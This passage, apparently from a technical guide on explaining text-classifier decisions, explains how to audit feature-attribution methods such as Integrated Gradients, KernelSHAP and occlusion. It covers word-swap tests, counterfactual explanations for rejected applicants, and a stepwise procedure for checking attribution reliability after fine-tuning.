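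An auditor usually wants to know whether a model uses something it should not, such as a person's sex. Attribution can suggest which words to examine, but swapping those words and comparing the answers gives better evidence. In the golf example, an auditor could replace both "Dave" and "His" with "Sarah" and "Her" in many such prompts and see whether the answers change. An audit that reports attributions should state the baseline, the number of steps or masks, and the random seed, because each can change which words rank highest. Attributions do not protect against a developer who trains a model to produce misleading ones.

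Someone whose application a model has rejected probably wants to know what would have led to a different decision. Showing them a change to the application that reversed the decision when tested on the model is more useful than giving them a score of 0.4 for one word, because replacing that word may still lead to rejection. If the person sees highlighted words anyway, those words should at least stay the same when the method runs again with another seed.

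### Checking a method before relying on it

The following procedure is a recommendation drawn from the evidence, and is untested as a whole.

1. Take at least 200 inputs that the model has not trained on, including some that it gets wrong. Score them with the candidate method, with random scores and with a cheap method such as the gradient norm. Replace the top-scored words with natural alternatives and count how often the prediction flips. With 200 inputs and flip rates near 22%, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could easily be chance. A candidate that does not clearly beat random scores is not worth using, and one that only matches the cheap method is not worth its extra cost.

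2. Compare gradient-based scores with occlusion on about 50 of these inputs. For 292-token texts, this takes 14,650 forward passes, or about four minutes at the speed that Yang and colleagues measured for KernelSHAP on BERT-base. Where the top words differ, replace each of them separately and then both together. If only the joint replacement changes the prediction, either word was enough, and occlusion's low scores are misleading. If no replacement changes the output noticeably, neither method has found a word that matters.

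3. Double the number of steps or masks until the top words stop changing. For Integrated Gradients, completeness provides a second check. For KernelSHAP, run each setting with at least two seeds, because a single run cannot show how much its scores depend on the masks.

4. Repeat all of this on the same inputs after every fine-tuning, even if accuracy has not changed. A step count or noise level that worked for the old checkpoint may not work for the new one. If replacing occlusion's top words still flips as many predictions as before, but replacing those from the gradient-based method flips fewer, the gradient-based method has probably become less reliable. The developer can then switch to occlusion or try an earlier checkpoint.
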